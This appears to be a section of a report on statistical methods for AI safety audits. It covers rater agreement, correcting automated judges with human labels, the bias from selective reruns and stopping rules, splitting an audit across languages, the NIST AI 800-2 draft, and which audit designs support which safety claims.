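An auditor who can't pay for two labels on every response can give a random subset to a second rater. Suppose the first rater labels 1,000 responses and the second labels 200 of them. In that subset, the first rater flags 18 responses and the second flags 26, and both flag 16 of the same ones. The second rater's flag rate is 4 points higher, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 to 7 points, and kappa is 0.69. With 20% more ratings, the auditor has learned that the failure rate depends on who labels the responses, but two raters are too few to show how much other people would differ.

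If failures are rare, a random subset of responses contains too few of them. If the first rater flags ten of 1,000 responses, the second rater should read all ten and a random sample of the other 990. Reading only the flagged responses would reveal false alarms but no missed failures. If the second rater finds two unsafe responses in a random sample of 100 from the 990, this suggests about 20 missed failures among the 990, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 70.

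The same approach works with an automated judge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to validate judges against people on a representative sample, and suggests prediction-powered inference as one way to improve the estimate. In its simplest form, the auditor adds a correction from the human labels:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all responses + (human rate − judge's rate) on the sample

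Suppose a judge flags 8% of 6,000 responses. A person then labels a random 300 of them and flags 33, while the judge flagged 24 of the same 300. That difference adds 3 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 11%. If the person flagged 15 responses that the judge passed, and passed six that the judge flagged, the standard error is about 1.6 points, compared with 1.8 for the 300 human labels alone. The gain is small because the judge and the person often disagree about which responses are unsafe. The corrected rate also depends on how strict the person is, and a stricter person would produce a higher rate.

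### Repeating only some prompts

Auditors can also save money by repeating only the prompts that look interesting, but this can badly distort the failure rate. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time on each of 1,000 prompts. It will fail on about 50 of them in the first run.

| What the auditor does | Expected failure rate reported |
|---|---|
| Runs every prompt once | 5% |
| Reruns only the failures once and counts those that fail again | 0.25% |
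| Reruns only the passes once and counts any failure | 9.75% |
| Reruns only the failures nine times and averages all ten runs of those prompts | 0.7% |
| Reruns only the passes nine times and averages all ten runs of those prompts | 9.3% |

Rerunning only the failures nine more times makes the model look safer than it is, even if the results are averaged, because the extra runs can correct unlucky failures but not lucky passes. Rerunning only the passes biases the result in the opposite direction.

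The auditor can avoid rerunning every prompt by using the two sets of runs for different purposes. The first run of every prompt gives the average failure rate. Fresh runs of selected prompts then show how often those prompts fail, excluding the first result because it was the basis for selecting them. Rerunning the 50 failures ten times takes 500 runs, compared with 10,000 for all 1,000 prompts. If nearly all of the new runs fail, the model has a fixed set of bad prompts. If about 5% fail, which is the average rate from the first run, the first failures were mostly chance.

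Some prompts that passed will fail occasionally, so the auditor should also rerun a random sample of passes. Prompts whose first response divided the raters are worth rerunning too. The prompt writers' intuition may be a poor guide to which prompts to rerun, because NIST found that people's difficulty labels for GPQA questions were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for models.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

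An auditor who stops at the first failure and divides one by the number of runs will, on average, overestimate the failure rate. If the true rate is 5%, the estimates average about 16%, because a failure on the first or second run gives an estimate of 100% or 50%. Stopping after a larger fixed number of failures, such as ten, works better. If the tenth failure comes on run N, 9/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate.

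Stopping after a clean result causes the opposite error. Suppose a model fails 3% of the time, and the developer tests it in batches of 100 runs, stops at the first batch with no failures and reports only that batch. The developer has a 39% chance of getting a clean batch within ten tries, even without changing the model. The developer should report every batch or fix the total number of runs before starting.

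Auditors can look at the data before the audit ends. An auditor comparing two models could plan five checks and stop early only if a check gives a p-value below 0.01. The total risk of finding a difference where none exists is then at most 5%.

The network advises evaluators to adjust prompts, settings and rubrics on one part of the data and report results from another, with 20% to 30% of the items held back as a starting point. In an audit of 100 prompts, that leaves too few for a safety claim, because zero failures in 25 held-back prompts would only put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 11%. The network says that the number of items matters more than the percentage, so a safety auditor could use a few dozen prompts for the pilot and keep the rest for the final test.

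### Dividing the budget between languages

If the auditor spreads the 6,000 ratings over ten languages, each language gets 600. With the same assumed variances, 200 prompts, one run and three raters give a standard error of 2.6 points per language. Two languages would have to differ by about 7 points for the difference to be statistically significant. With three languages and the same number of runs and raters, the standard error falls to about 2.0 points. Testing ten languages makes the auditor more likely to find a serious failure in at least one of them, but gives a less precise measure of how large it is.

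Raters make this design expensive, since ten languages with three raters each could require 30 people. Bilingual raters can reduce that number and improve comparisons between languages, because the same person's strictness applies to both.

The auditor should report each language separately. If a model fails 5% of the time in nine languages and 50% in the tenth, the average is 9.5%, which describes none of them. But the worst of ten results will look bad partly by chance. Even if all ten languages had the same true rate, the highest measured rate would be about 4 points above the average in a typical audit of this size. Before reporting that a model is unsafe in one language, the auditor should test that language again with new prompts.

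### What official guidance advises about repeated trials

On January 30, 2026, NIST released the first public draft of its voluntary guidance *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2). NIST invited comments until March 31 and does not appear to have published a final version since. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI systems.

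According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the NIST draft lists the number of trials per item as a scoring setting and presents it mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The draft also identifies the model's random sampling and the choice of test items as two sources of variation, and recommends that evaluators consider publishing results for individual items.

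The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, running each task five times, and found that reliability improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025. They argue that evaluators should report how much each task's result varies between runs and should not present a single run as proof of reliable capability.

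Each position is right for a different kind of claim. For an average failure rate, the number of runs is a trade-off, and the budget example shows that extra runs can be a poor use of money. A claim that a model behaves consistently requires repeated runs, but five are too few for rare safety failures, since a prompt that fails 5% of the time will pass all five runs 77% of the time.

The international network builds on NIST's draft and recommends several trials per item, starting with a small pilot to limit costs. It does not specify what evaluators with little money should prioritize. Under the assumptions used here, an auditor who wants an average rate should first add raters, and one who wants to know about particular prompts should first add runs.

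None of these designs measures how much a model adds to what a person could do with a search engine. The companies raised this issue as an objection to GAO's tests. Measuring it takes an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. NIST opened a separate draft on such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, for comment in November 2026.

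### The least design for each claim

The numbers in the last column are examples. Every report should also include the model version, the dates, the settings and the rule for labelling a response unsafe.

| Claim | Least design that supports it | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|
| The model can fail | One saved unsafe response, confirmed by a second reader | "The model gave this unsafe response to this prompt." |
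| It fails at a certain rate on these prompts | At least one run of every prompt, and several raters or a judge corrected with human labels | "Raters flagged 9% of responses to these 1,000 prompts (95% interval: 6% to 12%)." |
| It fails at a certain rate on requests of this kind | The same, with prompts drawn at random from a defined pool | "We estimate that 9% of responses to requests from this pool are unsafe (95% interval: 6% to 12%)." |
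| A particular prompt fails some of the time | Repeated runs of that prompt: 59 for a 95% chance of seeing a 5% failure | "This prompt produced an unsafe response in 3 of 59 runs." |
| One model fails more than another | The same prompts, number of runs and raters for both, with labels checked on both models | "Model A failed more often than model B on this test, by 4 points (95% interval: 1 to 7)." |
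| A model fails more in one language than another | Matched prompts with checked translations, and bilingual raters or several raters per language | "The model failed more often on the Telugu versions of these prompts than on the English ones." |
| The model does not fail | No design can support this claim; 3,000 safe responses to randomly drawn prompts support an upper limit | "We found no failures in 3,000 requests from this pool, so the failure rate is probably below 0.1%, if our raters missed none." |
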